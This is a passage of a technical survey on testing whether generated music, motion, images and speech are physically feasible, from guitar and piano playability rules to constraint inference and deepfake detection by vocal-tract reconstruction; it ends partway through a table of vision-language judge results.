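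| Check | What it measures | *Text2Score* (%) | ComposerX (%) | MIDI-LLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch range | Notes within the instrument's range | 97.75 | 85.11 | 95.77 |
| Pitch span | Chords whose highest and lowest notes are close enough together | 99.56 | 98.74 | 95.31 |
| Monophonic correctness | Time steps with only one pitch, in parts for instruments such as the flute | 97.49 | 91.00 | 69.96 |
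| Rhythmic overlap | Notes in such parts that don't start before the previous one ends | 99.24 | 90.06 | 92.81 |
| Total playability | Average over all checks, with each instrument weighted equally | 98.81 | 90.29 | 90.31 |

The scores cover only files that a program could open, which excludes half of ComposerX's output. Most are shares of notes, chords or time steps, not of whole pieces. A pitch-range score of 97.75 percent means about one note in 44 was out of range, and one such note makes a part unplayable as written.

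MIDI-LLM scored low on monophonic correctness because it wrote chords for single-note instruments in about 30 percent of time steps. The one-note limit holds for ordinary playing, although a flautist or trombonist can produce two pitches at once by humming while playing.

### One string, one note

The span between pitches does not determine whether a guitarist can play them. In standard tuning, the open strings are MIDI notes 40, 45, 50, 55, 59 and 64, where each step is one semitone and 60 is middle C. Each fret raises a string by one semitone, so a guitar with 24 frets covers notes 40 to 88.

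A guitarist can easily play notes 40 and 88 together, though they are at opposite ends of the range, by sounding the open lowest string and pressing the highest string at fret 24 with one finger. Notes 40 and 41 are both in range and only a semitone apart, but they can't sound together. The next string starts at 45, so both notes exist only on the lowest string, at frets 0 and 1, and a string sounds one note at a time. The same is true of any two notes from 40 to 44. No limit on pitch span can allow the first pair and rule out the second.

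Reach is a separate problem. Note 41 exists only at fret 1 of the lowest string, and note 84 only at fret 20 of the highest. They are on different strings, so the instrument can sound both, but they are too far apart for one hand. Each fret shortens the vibrating string by the same proportion, so the distance between frets $m$ and $n$ on strings of length $L$ is

$$L\,(2^{-m/12} - 2^{-n/12}).$$

On a guitar with a typical string length of 650 mm, frets 1 and 20 are 41 cm apart. A guitarist can still play notes at both frets together by two-handed tapping, in which the hand that normally plucks the strings also presses them against the frets.

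Kaliakatsos-Papakostas, Bastas and colleagues (2022), in *A Machine Learning Approach for MIDI to Guitar Tablature Conversion*, turn these two limits into a test. An arrangement is playable if each string has at most one note and all fretted notes lie within a window of six frets. Open strings don't count toward the window because they need no finger. Since a score doesn't specify strings, the program has to search:

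1. For each note $p$, list every string whose open pitch $o$ gives a fret $p - o$ between 0 and 24.
2. Form every combination that takes one position for each note.
3. Discard combinations that use a string twice.
4. Discard combinations whose fretted notes don't fit in the window.

If no arrangement remains, the chord is unplayable under these rules. The program then looks for a playable arrangement with one fewer note. For the impossible pair, it would drop either 40 or 41.

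For example, the notes in the chord 45, 52 and 57 have two, three and four possible positions, respectively, which gives 24 combinations. Only eight of these use three different strings, and five of those fit in the window.

Other systems use slightly different limits. *TART* (2026), a program that turns guitar recordings into tablature, excludes chords with a fret span greater than 5 as it writes. A window of six frets allows a difference of five between the highest and lowest fret, so the two rules are the same if "span" means that difference. If it means the number of frets covered, they differ by one. *Playability-Aware Audio-to-Tablature Guitar Transcription via Diffusion Models* (2026) measures the excess with a formula that can serve as a training penalty:

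$$\max\left(0, \frac{(f_{\max} - f_{\min}) - M}{M}\right),$$

where $f_{\max}$ and $f_{\min}$ are the highest and lowest fretted positions and $M$ is the largest feasible difference. With $M = 5$, a difference of six frets gives 0.2, and frets 1 and 20 give 2.8.

Frets get closer together toward the body of a guitar. By the formula for string lengths, frets 1 and 6 are 15 cm apart, while frets 12 and 17 are 8 cm apart. A limit counted in frets that suits the middle of the neck is therefore too loose near the headstock, and a limit in centimetres would fit the hand better.

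The test also doesn't count fingers. A chord that uses frets 1 to 6 in order, from the lowest string to the highest, passes because it uses each string once and fits in the window. But one finger can cover several strings only at the same fret, so this chord needs six fingers, and a guitarist has four on the neck, or five with the thumb. A better test would count the fingers needed, allowing one finger to lie flat across neighbouring strings.

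### Choosing between fingerings

The search usually finds several playable arrangements, and they are not equally easy. Hamberger, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Fretting-Transformer*, use a cost function for moving from one note to the next. If the first note is at fret $p$ and the next at fret $q$, the cost is

$$d = w\,|q - p| + 0.25\,(p + q) + v.$$

The weight $w$ is 0.5 for a move to a higher fret and 0.75 otherwise, because frets are closer together higher up. The middle term gives high positions a larger penalty because the strings there are further from the neck and harder to press. The last term, $v$, is 0.25 for the same or a neighbouring string and 0.5 for a larger jump.

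The table shows this function's results for the five arrangements from the example, with the notes played one after another from lowest to highest. String 6 is the lowest and string 1 the highest.

| Note 45 | Note 52 | Note 57 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| String 5, open | String 4, fret 2 | String 3, fret 2 | 3.00 |
| String 6, fret 5 | String 4, fret 2 | String 3, fret 2 | 5.75 |
| String 6, fret 5 | String 5, fret 7 | String 4, fret 7 | 8.00 |
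| String 6, fret 5 | String 5, fret 7 | String 3, fret 2 | 10.75 |
| String 5, open | String 6, fret 12 | String 4, fret 7 | 18.25 |

The cheapest arrangement is the one that most guitarists would choose. For a whole melody, a program can't compare every sequence of positions, because 100 notes with five positions each have $5^{100}$ of them. Instead it can work forward and store only the cheapest way to reach each position:

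$$C_t(q) = \min_p \left[\,C_{t-1}(p) + d(p, q)\,\right].$$

This takes 25 comparisons per step, or about 2,500 in all. Hamberger and colleagues describe an earlier program that uses a related method called A\*, which explores the most promising partial sequences first.

The cost function is a rough guide. Hamberger and colleagues give its range as 0 to 18.5, but by their formula even repeating an open string costs 0.25, and moving from fret 24 back to an open string costs more than 24. That move is also much easier than its cost suggests, because an open string needs no finger. *Explicit Note-Event Tokenization and Pitch-Validity Constrained Decoding for MIDI-to-Tablature Transcription* notes that such methods are limited more generally by their hand-designed costs, each of which covers only a short transition.

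A cost also differs from a limit, because it only ranks the arrangements that the limits allow. The fingering with a cost of 18.25 is awkward but possible, so a program that tests feasibility should accept it.

### Keys, hands and the pedal

On a piano, keys farther apart in pitch are also farther apart on the keyboard, so a hand's reach can be written as a limit in semitones. With a limit of 15 semitones per hand, a program can test whether a chord is playable by working up from its lowest key. The left hand takes that key and every other key within 15 semitones above it. The right hand takes the lowest key left over and every key within 15 semitones above that. If any key remains, two hands can't strike the chord.

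Two hands cannot play keys 36, 60 and 84 at once, because if the left hand covers 36 to 51 and the right hand covers 60 to 75, neither can reach 84. The program should also count the keys assigned to each hand. More than five is suspicious but not always impossible, because a thumb can press two neighbouring keys, and Henry Cowell wrote clusters of notes for the whole forearm.

One person can still make the same three notes sound together on a piano. The sustain pedal lifts the dampers that normally stop each string when the player releases its key, so the strings keep ringing. A pianist can hold the pedal down, play 36, and then move a hand to play 60 and 84. Three ten-note chords played with the pedal down leave up to thirty notes sounding. A program that counted sounding notes would reject a great deal of ordinary piano music, so the rule has to count the keys the player is striking or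 holding at each moment. This is possible because MIDI records the pedal separately from the keys. But some files extend each note for as long as it sounds, and then a program can't tell a held key from a string ringing under the pedal.

The 15-semitone limit in *Text2Score* is wider than many pianists can reach. *Pianist Hand Spans* (Boyle, Boyle and Booker, 2015) found large differences in span between men and women among 473 adult pianists, and smaller ones between ethnic groups. Highly acclaimed soloists tended to have larger spans. Stanford's *Are your hands too small or is the piano too big* reports that, in a 2015 survey of 473 pianists, about 13 percent of women and 76 percent of men could comfortably play fast repeated octaves. An octave is 12 semitones, so pianists have less usable reach when they play fast, repeated notes. PASK, a group that campaigns for pianos with narrower keys,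 puts the ratio of men to women who can reach a tenth at nearly six to one. A tenth is 15 or 16 semitones, so the *Text2Score* limit suits far more men than women.

Hand spans vary widely even among trained musicians. PASK's *Earlier hand span studies* cites measurements of nearly 400 musicians at a Texas university, in which the largest and smallest spans differed by about 11 cm, close to the width of five white keys.

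A hand's reach depends on how far it opens as well as how long it is. Lee's *Hand biomechanics in skilled pianists playing a scale in thirds* cites the piano researcher Otto Ortmann's comparison of a small hand that opened to 127° with a large one that opened to 75°. The pianist with the smaller hand had the advantage. As a rough calculation, if the thumb and little finger are treated as straight rods of equal length $r$ that meet at an angle $\theta$, their tips are $2r\sin(\theta/2)$ apart, which is $1.79r$ at 127° and $1.22r$ at 75°. The hand that opens to 75° would have to be 47 percent longer than the other to reach as far.

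Speed also varies between fingers. In a standard finger-tapping test, healthy adults tap roughly five times a second with the index finger. *Finger-tapping ability in male and female pianists and nonmusician controls* found that the ring and little fingers moved more slowly than the index and middle fingers, but the gap was much smaller in pianists. Pianists can also repeat a key faster by alternating fingers on it. A single maximum speed for a pianist is therefore crude, and a careful rule would have to assign a finger to each note first, as the guitar rule assigns strings.

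### Breath

The simple checks treat a wind instrument as something that plays one note at a time within a range. A player also has to breathe, and whether a note is possible depends on how much air the earlier notes have used. Suppose that a player has $V$ litres of usable air after breathing in, and that note $i$ lasts $d_i$ seconds and uses $f_i$ litres per second. Between two breaths the notes must satisfy

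$$\sum_i f_i\, d_i \le V.$$

A wind player with 4 litres of air and a flow of 0.2 litres per second can continue for 20 seconds, which is six bars of four beats at 72 beats per minute. If loud playing doubles the flow, the player can continue for only three bars. These figures are illustrative, because flow depends on the instrument, pitch and loudness. Oboists use so little air that they often run short of oxygen before they run out of air, so oboe parts also need a limit on the time since the last breath.

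A program that checks whether a wind melody is playable needs a rule for where the player can breathe. Players breathe during rests, but they also often shorten a note at the end of a phrase to take a quick breath where no rest is written. A test that allows breaths only at rests would therefore reject playable melodies, but allowing a breath after every note would let unmusical ones through. A reasonable compromise is to also allow a breath after any note long enough to be shortened by a fraction of a second.

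Circular breathing removes the limit that breath sets on phrase length. The player stores air in the cheeks and pushes it out with the cheek muscles while breathing in through the nose, so the sound continues without a break. Didgeridoo players do this routinely, and some reed and brass players learn it. Most clarinettists cannot play an unbroken two-minute line, but one who has learned circular breathing can.

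### A piano without a pianist

A self-playing piano makes it possible to separate the player's limits from the instrument's. The Yamaha Disklavier is a real piano in which computer-controlled electromagnets move the keys. *Amanous* (Bae, 2026) describes a program that composes for it, using chords and speeds that no person could manage. The tests include 40-note chords repeated twice a second and a six-octave run with 25 milliseconds between notes.

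The rules about span, fingers and hands don't apply here, but the mechanism has its own limits. After a strike, a key needs about 50 milliseconds to return before striking again, so no key can sound more than about 20 times a second. Bae's program therefore produces a trill of 30 notes a second by alternating between keys. With two keys, each strikes every 67 milliseconds, which gives it enough time to return.

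The program enforces the limit by deleting any strike that comes less than 50 milliseconds after the last one it kept on the same key. In one 74-second piece, it deleted 560 of 6,591 notes, or 8.5 percent. The piece's sections average 64 to 117 notes a second.

Loudness affects which notes are possible. A soft strike takes longer to reach the string than a loud one, and Bae assumes a delay of 30 milliseconds for the softest notes and 10 for the loudest. The program sends each command early by the expected delay so that the note sounds on time. If a loud note and then a soft note are due 60 milliseconds apart on the same key, the commands go out only 40 milliseconds apart, which is too close together, so the program has to delete the soft note. It would keep both notes if they were both loud.

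Bae calculated these results and didn't play or measure anything on an instrument. The reset time is a product specification, and the delay curve is an assumption that would need calibration for each piano. Whatever the exact figures, a pianist can play only music that satisfies the limits of both the body and the instrument, while a self-playing piano has to satisfy only the instrument's.

Recordings of pianists don't separate the limits of the hand from those of the instrument. Bae points out that large piano collections consist of music written for human hands, so they contain neither a 40-note chord, which a Disklavier can play, nor a key struck 30 times a second, which it can't.

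### Stating whose limits they are

Each of these rules holds only for a stated body, instrument, tuning and technique. Changing any of them can change the answer:

- **Body:** two keys 15 semitones apart are within reach of some pianists' hands but not of others'.
- **Instrument:** note 84 needs a twentieth fret, and many classical guitars have only 19.
- **Tuning:** notes 43 and 44 can't sound together in standard tuning. In the common open G tuning the two lowest strings are at 38 and 43, so a guitarist can play 43 on one and 44 at fret 6 of the other.
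- **Technique:** two-handed tapping makes 41 and 84 playable together.

A program should therefore take these facts as inputs instead of building one set of them into the rule. Hamberger and colleagues give their model two of them, the tuning and the position of the capo (a clamp that shortens all the strings at once), and train it on four tunings and on capo positions from 0 to 7. With a capo at fret 2 in standard tuning, the lowest note rises from 40 to 42, and the search can start from the new open pitches without any other change.

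The values to use depend on the purpose of the test. A composer writing for one pianist should use that pianist's reach, even if it is only an octave. Someone looking for music that no person could play should use the largest reach and the widest set of techniques on record, because stricter limits would also reject music that some people can play.

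## Inferring limits that nobody has written down

The rules for guitars and pianos came from people who already knew how those instruments work. For other processes, the only evidence may be a collection of outputs. Suppose a collection of piano music contains no one-handed chord wider than 16 semitones. Pianists' hands may be too small to play one. The reason may also be notation, because composers often mark a wide chord with a wavy line, which means the pianist should roll it, and a recording then shows the notes one after another. Or the composers may have disliked the sound. The collection would look the same in each case.

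### What an absence proves

Let $p$ be the share of wider chords in all the music that the collection samples. The probability that $n$ independent chords include none of them is $(1-p)^n$. Ruling out every $p$ that makes this probability less than 5 percent leaves, with 95 percent confidence,

$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 = 2.996$. Ten thousand chords without a wide one therefore put the share of wide chords below about 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. They don't prove that wide chords are impossible. If one chord in a million were wide, about 99 out of 100 collections of this size would still contain none.

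Chords in the same piece also tend to resemble one another. If the 10,000 chords come from 50 pieces, and each piece either uses wide chords freely or avoids them, the effective sample size is 50. Up to about 6 percent of all pieces could then use wide chords.

Most absences are even less informative. A piano's 88 keys allow about 2.3 million different four-note chords, so a collection of 10,000 chords leaves out more than 99 percent of them. A missing chord is informative only if there was a reason to expect it.

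### Cheaper actions that nobody takes

Effort can provide such a reason. If people keep taking the long way round when a shorter one seems open, something probably blocks the shorter way. In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018) used this idea to infer limits on movement. They assume that the quantity people minimise is known, along with the start, the goal and the ways the person or vehicle can move. If a demonstrated path has the lowest value of that quantity among paths that obey every limit, then any path with a lower value that obeys the known limits must break an unknown one.

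Suppose someone walks across a grid of three rows and three columns, from the middle-left cell to the middle-right cell, by the shortest open path. Each step goes to any neighbouring cell, including diagonally. The path through the centre has length 2, the paths through the top-middle and bottom-middle cells have length 2.83 each, and every other path has length at least 3. If the walker goes through the top-middle cell, the centre must be blocked, because only the path through it is shorter. The walk doesn't show whether the bottom-middle cell is blocked, because the path through it is just as long as the one taken.

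On larger grids, a cheaper path usually crosses several unvisited cells, any of which could be blocked. A program therefore searches for labelings in which every cell on a demonstrated path is safe and every cheaper path has at least one unsafe cell. Chou and colleagues tried this on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there are $2^{25}$, or about 34 million, possible sets of unsafe cells. The table shows how many remain after each demonstration.

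| Evidence used | 1 path | 2 paths | 3 paths | 4 paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated paths only | 262,144 | 4,096 | 1,024 | 256 |
| Demonstrated and cheaper paths | 11,648 | 48 | 12 | 3 |

More demonstrations couldn't reduce the last three sets to one. The sets differ only in two cells, and every lower-cost path that passes through one of these cells also passes through the other. At least one of the two is unsafe, but the method can't determine which.

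Chou and colleagues also prove that the method can identify unsafe states with certainty only near the edge of an unsafe region. To prove that a state is unsafe, it needs a path that outperforms the demonstration and whose other states are all known to be safe. That path must enter the region in one step and leave in the next, so the state can't be more than one step from the edge. The method can't prove that the interior is unsafe, even though an obstacle usually fills it.

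People also don't find the optimal path exactly. For paths people steered in a driving simulator, Chou and colleagues treated an alternative as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90 percent of the demonstrated path's. Between 90 and 100 percent, they steadily lowered the probability that it was unsafe to zero.

### The most likely constraint

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build imperfect choices into the method. They assume that people choose a path $\xi$ with probability

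$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z},$$

where $R$ is the reward, here minus the distance, and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{R}$ over all allowed paths. Forbidding some paths makes $Z$ smaller, so the remaining paths become more probable. The best constraint is the one that makes the demonstrations most probable without forbidding any of them.

In the nine-cell example, counting only the three two-step paths, the centre path has a probability of 53 percent and the other two have 23 percent each. If five of ten walkers go through the top and five through the bottom, forbidding the centre makes their walks about 2,000 times more probable. But if there is only one walk, through the top, the best explanation under this rule is that the centre and the bottom are both blocked, which raises the walk's probability to 1. An unrestricted search always forbids everything missing from the demonstrations.

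To prevent this, Scobee and Sastry add one constraint at a time, choosing whichever removes the most probability. They stop when the next constraint would improve the fit by less than a threshold. In a simulated grid of 81 cells with 100 demonstrations, the method found most of the planted constraints. It missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because the goal was to the right and walkers would hardly ever have made that move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a low threshold, it fitted the data well but added many false constraints.

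They also learned the reward from walks without an obstacle, then recorded 16 volunteers walking around one on the floor. The method found the obstacle but marked only some of its cells, and it wrongly marked three free cells.

This method can find a constraint only if it holds in every demonstration. In a music collection, one mistranscribed chord would be enough to hide a real limit on a player's reach.

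### Doomed states and learned dynamics

Later research calls the problem *inverse constraint learning*. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes a common procedure that alternates between two steps. The first trains a simulated agent to earn as much reward as possible under the current guess at the constraint. The second trains a classifier to separate the situations the agent reaches from those the expert reaches, and this classifier becomes the next guess.

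Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* that even a perfect version of this procedure recovers every state from which breaking the limit is inevitable, rather than the limit itself. A fast car one metre from a tree hasn't crashed, but it can no longer stop. Safe drivers avoid that state just as they avoid the tree, so their driving doesn't reveal which of the two is the actual limit. Similarly, a clarinettist who starts a 20-second phrase with ten seconds of air can play the first notes but is bound to run out.

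The inferred region therefore depends on who gave the demonstrations. Qadri and colleagues simulated two vehicles, one of which could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other, and trained on about 200 routes around the same round obstacle. The region inferred from the agile vehicle nearly matched the obstacle, and the region from the clumsy one was larger. A constraint learned from the clumsy vehicle would make an agile one avoid places it could safely go. They suggest, but did not test, inferring a constraint from each of several different vehicles and keeping only the states that all of them avoid. For pianists, that would mean keeping only the limits that apply even to the largest hands.

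Many methods also need examples of violations, which are dangerous to collect with a real robot. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, generate them instead. They train a network on safe demonstrations to predict the result of each action, then change the expert's actions slightly and use the network to predict the new results. If a changed version would have earned more reward, they treat it as evidence of a violation. They prove that this is correct if the expert is optimal and the predictions and estimates of future reward are exact, but they don't expect these conditions to hold in practice.

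In four simulated mazes, the area shared by the inferred and true unsafe regions, divided by the area that either covers, averaged 0.71, compared with 0.43 for an earlier method that also had data that could include violations. But they marked the 15 percent of positions with the highest scores as unsafe for every method, so the comparison tests the region's location and shape, not its size. In another test, given the form of the constraint and one demonstration, the method estimated a position limit of −3 as −2.98 for one simulated robot but as −2.05 for another, whose demonstration was further from optimal.

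Most of these methods evaluate each moment separately, so they can't represent a limit on breath. *ILCL* (2025) extends the approach to constraints on the order and timing of events.

### Physical limit or convention

Scobee and Sastry illustrate constraints with a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as behaviour that never appears in the car's trajectories. A generated video of a car driving at 120 km/h shows something illegal but physically possible, so judging whether a video is infeasible requires knowing which kind of limit it breaks.

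Music makes the problem harder because nobody knows what reward the musicians are maximizing. Guitarists probably try to save effort when they choose a fingering for a given chord, so if nobody uses a fingering that seems easier, that is some evidence of a limit. Composers may want a chord to be difficult, or care only about how it sounds. Methods that infer limits from easier alternatives that nobody uses therefore suit fingerings much better than whole pieces.

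Comparing groups can help identify the cause. A limit due to anatomy should change with hand size, and one due to taste should change with period or style. But these causes are hard to separate when, for example, the composers of one period all wrote for their own hands. Asking a pianist to play the missing chord is a more direct test.

### Asking near the boundary

A few well-chosen questions are enough to find a limit that has a simple form. If a pianist can reach 12 semitones but not 24, and can reach every span up to their maximum, four yes-or-no questions are enough to find that maximum, because each halves the remaining range. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) applies a similar idea to demonstrations, choosing start and goal points so that the expert's next path reduces uncertainty about the constraint.

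Limits that depend on several quantities need a more general method. For example, the largest stretch that a guitarist can manage grows towards the body of the guitar, where the frets are closer together, so the boundary is a curve. Chen and Fuge (2017), in *Active Expansion Sampling for Learning Feasible Domains in an Unbounded Input Space*, find such boundaries by querying a simulator or a person. They fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates a feasibility score $\bar f(x)$ at each point, positive if it predicts that the point is feasible, and a variance $V(x)$ for its uncertainty. The probability that the prediction is wrong by more than a margin $\varepsilon$ is

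$$p_\varepsilon(x) = \Phi\left(-\frac{|\bar f(x)| + \varepsilon}{\sqrt{V(x)}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method then chooses its questions as follows:

1. While the estimated boundary has points where $p_\varepsilon$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, ask about one of those points.
2. When none remain, ask about the nearest point elsewhere with $p_\varepsilon \ge \tau$, which gradually extends the search outward.
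3. If an answer reveals another boundary, return to the first step.

Because the search expands, nobody has to guess how far it should go. Chen and Fuge tested this on a mathematical function with three separate feasible regions, using 350 questions. They measured accuracy by F1, which combines the share of points predicted to be feasible that actually are with the share of all feasible points that the method finds. Their method scored 0.90. A comparison method that searched a fixed box scored 0.83 when the box fitted the regions tightly, 0.75 when it was too large and 0.41 when it cut some of them off. On an engineering problem, choosing the breadth and height of a loaded beam, their method scored 0.93 after 242 questions. Most of its errors were at the two sharp tips of the crescent-shaped feasible region, because the model assumes that similar designs have similar feasibility.

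Chen and Fuge also guarantee that, at any point already explored, the prediction is wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ with probability at most $\tau$. This guarantee assumes that the Gaussian process describes the problem well, and it is weak at the settings they used for most comparisons, where $\tau$ is about 0.35. The good scores are experimental results and do not follow from the guarantee.

A guitarist could answer a few hundred questions, but not the 100 million that the general method described earlier needs. The method needs so few questions only when there are few quantities to vary, and its accuracy fell when there were more. Chen and Fuge also note that the method can't search the pixels of an image directly, because most combinations of pixels don't form a realistic picture.

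Choosing carefully which inputs to check matters less when each check takes very little effort. *SYNTHICS* (Vepsäläinen, 2026) generates random equations that resemble physical laws and finds the valid inputs of each by probing it directly. An equation containing $\sqrt{x_1 - x_2}$, for example, requires $x_1 \ge x_2$.

### Starting from the generator's faults

Researchers can look for patterns in a generator's errors instead of inferring the limits first. Tang, Sinha and Liu (2025) do this for images in *How does My Model Fail?*, using a tool they call Matryoshka Transcoders.

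Two people labelled 3,410 generated images as physically plausible or not, and found errors in 2,522 of them. Tang and colleagues added 5,000 real photographs as plausible examples and trained a classifier on the whole set. The classifier passes each image through CLIP, an existing network that learned to match images with captions. A small network then reduces CLIP's 768 output numbers to 256 and uses those to classify the image as plausible or not.

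They then trained a *transcoder*, which computes the 256 numbers from the 768 by way of up to 2,048 features, only a few of which are active for any image. This restriction encourages each feature to respond to one recognisable thing. Training minimises

$$\sum_{m} \lVert h - (W z_{0:m} + b) \rVert^2,$$

where $h$ is the list of 256 numbers, $z_{0:m}$ contains the first $m$ features, and $W$ and $b$ are learned. The sum runs over $m$ = 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048. The first 128 features must work on their own, so they tend to capture broad patterns, and the later ones add detail.

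To name a feature, the researchers showed Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that handles both text and images, the 20 images that most activated the feature. They asked the model what the images had in common and then whether the images shared a physical error. One feature responded to tennis scenes with distorted bodies, and another to posters with malformed text.

A feature counted as an error feature if at least 95 percent of the images that activated it contained errors. This was true of 16.0 percent of the features, compared with 12.7 percent for an ordinary transcoder and 6.5 percent for a sparse autoencoder, a related tool that reconstructs its own input. Many of the other features scored between 70 and 80 percent, which is about what a feature unrelated to errors would score, since 74 percent of the labelled generated images contained errors.

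Finally, they counted how many error features were active in an average image from each of eight generators, using 5,000 test images.

| Generator | Active error features per image |
|---|---|
| FLUX | 38.0 |
| Kolors | 40.8 |
| Stable Cascade | 43.1 |
| SDXL-large | 46.8 |
| SDXL-medium | 48.7 |
| DALL-E 3 | 49.8 |
| SDXL-base | 53.1 |
| SDXL-turbo | 74.2 |

One distorted hand can activate many features, so these numbers are not violation rates, and an average FLUX image doesn't have 38 faults. The table supports a rough ranking at most, and even that depends on what the features detect.

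One of the error features responds to hand-drawn and painted styles, which break no physical limit. This may be because most of the plausible examples were photographs, so the classifier could learn that a drawing is probably implausible. A generator that produces more drawings would then score worse without making more physical errors. The choice of training images introduces the same confusion of limit and convention that affects demonstrations.

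Nobody had to list the faults in advance, but the two labellers had to notice them. Labellers who don't play the guitar would probably miss a note below the instrument's range, and training a classifier on their labels would not push it to develop a feature for such notes.

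## Checking a single output

A program given a guitar's range will catch a note below it, but only if the notes it receives are accurate. There are four main ways to decide whether one output is feasible, each with its own requirements and weaknesses.

| Method | What it needs | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | A written limit, and the output in symbols such as notes or joint positions | Mistakes in converting the output to symbols look like violations |
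| Process reconstruction | A physical model of how such an output comes about | The physical model fits only some outputs, or the conversion fails first |
| Judge model | A model that can look at images and answer questions about them | It misses real faults or reports faults that aren't there |
| Signal inside the generator | The generator's network and some labelled examples | An error that the network makes confidently goes unnoticed |

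### From sound to notes

The playability rules for guitar and piano work on a list of notes. A score or a MIDI file already contains that list, but a recording doesn't, so a program has to transcribe the recording first.

Transcription programs can confuse a note with its overtones, and the resulting errors can look exactly like violations. A string that vibrates at one frequency also vibrates at two and three times that frequency, which is 12 and about 19 semitones higher. Suppose a guitarist plays MIDI note 76, at fret 12 of the highest string, and the program reports the second of these overtones as a separate note. The list then contains note 95, which is seven semitones above the top of a 24-fret guitar. If the program instead places A2 an octave too low, the list contains note 33, seven semitones below the lowest string.

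If the program wrongly puts one note in 1,000 out of range, about 39 percent of playable 500-note guitar parts will contain at least one false violation. At one note in 10,000, the share is still about 5 percent. Running the same program on recordings of real guitarists measures the rate of false violations, but somebody has to listen to the passage to tell whether a particular violation is real.

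### Reconstructing the vocal tract

Another approach is to infer from the output what body would have had to produce it. *Who Are You (I Really Wanna Know)?* (Blue, Warren et al., 2022) does this for speech. The shape of the vocal tract, the airway from the vocal cords to the lips, determines which frequencies come out strongly. A recording therefore contains evidence about the tract's shape, but a speech generator has no tract to constrain its output.

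They model the tract as a row of short tubes of equal length but different widths. At their sampling rate of 16,000 measurements a second, each tube is 1.07 cm long, so an average tract of 15.5 cm needs 15 tubes. Where two tubes meet, part of the sound wave reflects. If the areas of the two tubes are $A_k$ and $A_{k+1}$, the strength of the reflection is

$$r_k = \frac{A_{k+1} - A_k}{A_{k+1} + A_k}.$$

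The method then has five steps:

1. A speech recogniser transcribes the recording, and a second program marks when each speech sound begins and ends.
2. The method divides each pair of neighbouring sounds within a word into overlapping windows of about 35 milliseconds and measures the strength of each frequency in each window.
3. Starting from a tube of constant width, it adjusts the reflections until the model produces nearly the same frequencies as the recording.
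4. It converts the reflections into areas with $A_{k+1} = A_k(1+r_k)/(1-r_k)$, starting from an assumed area of 3.7 cm² at the vocal cords.
5. It compares the areas with thresholds for the same pair of sounds, and a majority vote decides whether the recording is fake.

The method calculates every other area from an assumed first one, so it recovers the relative shape of a tract better than its true size. The comparison can still work because the same assumption applies to real and generated speech.

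For the pair of sounds in "doe", the generated speech implied a vocal tract about the size and shape of a drinking straw. Blue and colleagues found the same fault in more than 350 pairs of sounds. The estimated tracts also varied much less for generated speech than for real speech.

They tested the method on 249 speakers and on copies of their voices made with an open-source cloning program. With each speaker's sentences joined into one recording, they report 99.9 percent precision (the share of flagged recordings that are fake), 99.5 percent recall (the share of fakes flagged), and false alarms on 2.5 percent of real recordings. These figures are inconsistent, because with equal numbers of real and fake recordings, that many false alarms would limit precision to about 97.5 percent. By any of these figures, the method separated the two groups almost completely. Given only one sentence per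 speaker, it caught 92.4 percent of the fakes.

Blue and colleagues set the thresholds by comparing real and fake voices from a different set of speakers, with the fakes made by the same cloning program. The thresholds therefore reflect that program's faults and may not match the limits of human anatomy. When they applied the thresholds to nine clips from a commercial generator, Lyrebird, the method failed to detect the fakes. They then chose new thresholds using the Lyrebird clips and detected all nine, but this is weak evidence because they chose and tested the thresholds on the same few clips.

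The tube model is anatomically accurate only for vowels, which make up about 38 percent of English speech sounds. The method also has the transcription problem. On ASVspoof2019, a public collection of fake speech, the recogniser made so many word errors that these errors alone were enough to identify the fakes. Detecting fakes this way doesn't show whether a human vocal tract could have produced the speech.

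There is little direct evidence of how this method performs on newer speech systems. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) lists it among detectors based on phonetics, and notes that broad acoustic differences between real and synthetic speech have become subtler. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) still lists errors in vowel resonances, which depend on the shape of the vocal tract, as a typical fault of generated speech, but the list doesn't show how common these errors are.

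The closest recent test, *An Initial Study of Physiological Markers for Deepfake Speech Detection* (Staněk, Frič and colleagues, 2026), uses other traces of the body. It measured 36 properties of breathing, voice and timing in 12,198 real and 70,085 fake recordings, each at least 14 seconds long. The best classifier had an equal error rate of 21.4 percent, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates match, it rejected 21.4 percent of real recordings and accepted 21.4 percent of fakes. Guessing gives 50 percent. On a collection left out of training, the best equal error rate was 32.8 percent. *Pitch Imperfect* (2025), which used the pitch and rhythm of speech, reported 24.7 percent.

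These results are much weaker than the 2022 ones, but they come from different methods and data, so they don't show that vocal tract reconstruction has stopped working. Staněk and colleagues also warn that some of their collections contain only real or only fake speech, so the classifier may have partly learned to tell the collections apart. In one of their models, a longer average breath counted as evidence of a fake. People can take long breaths, so that marker measures how typical a recording is rather than whether a person could have produced it.

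### Models as judges

Vision-language models, which take images and text as input, need neither symbols nor a physical model. Developers increasingly use them to screen generated images. *SalArt-VQA* tests how well they do this on 475 generated images with one obvious fault each, such as a malformed hand, and 356 real photographs with similar content. Four multiple-choice questions ask whether there is a fault, which part of the image it affects, which box contains it and what is wrong. The table shows results for five of the 20 models tested and for people.

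| Judge | Faulty images flagged (%) | Real photographs cleared (%) | All four questions right on faulty images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 50.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 86.3 | 68.3 | 33.3 |
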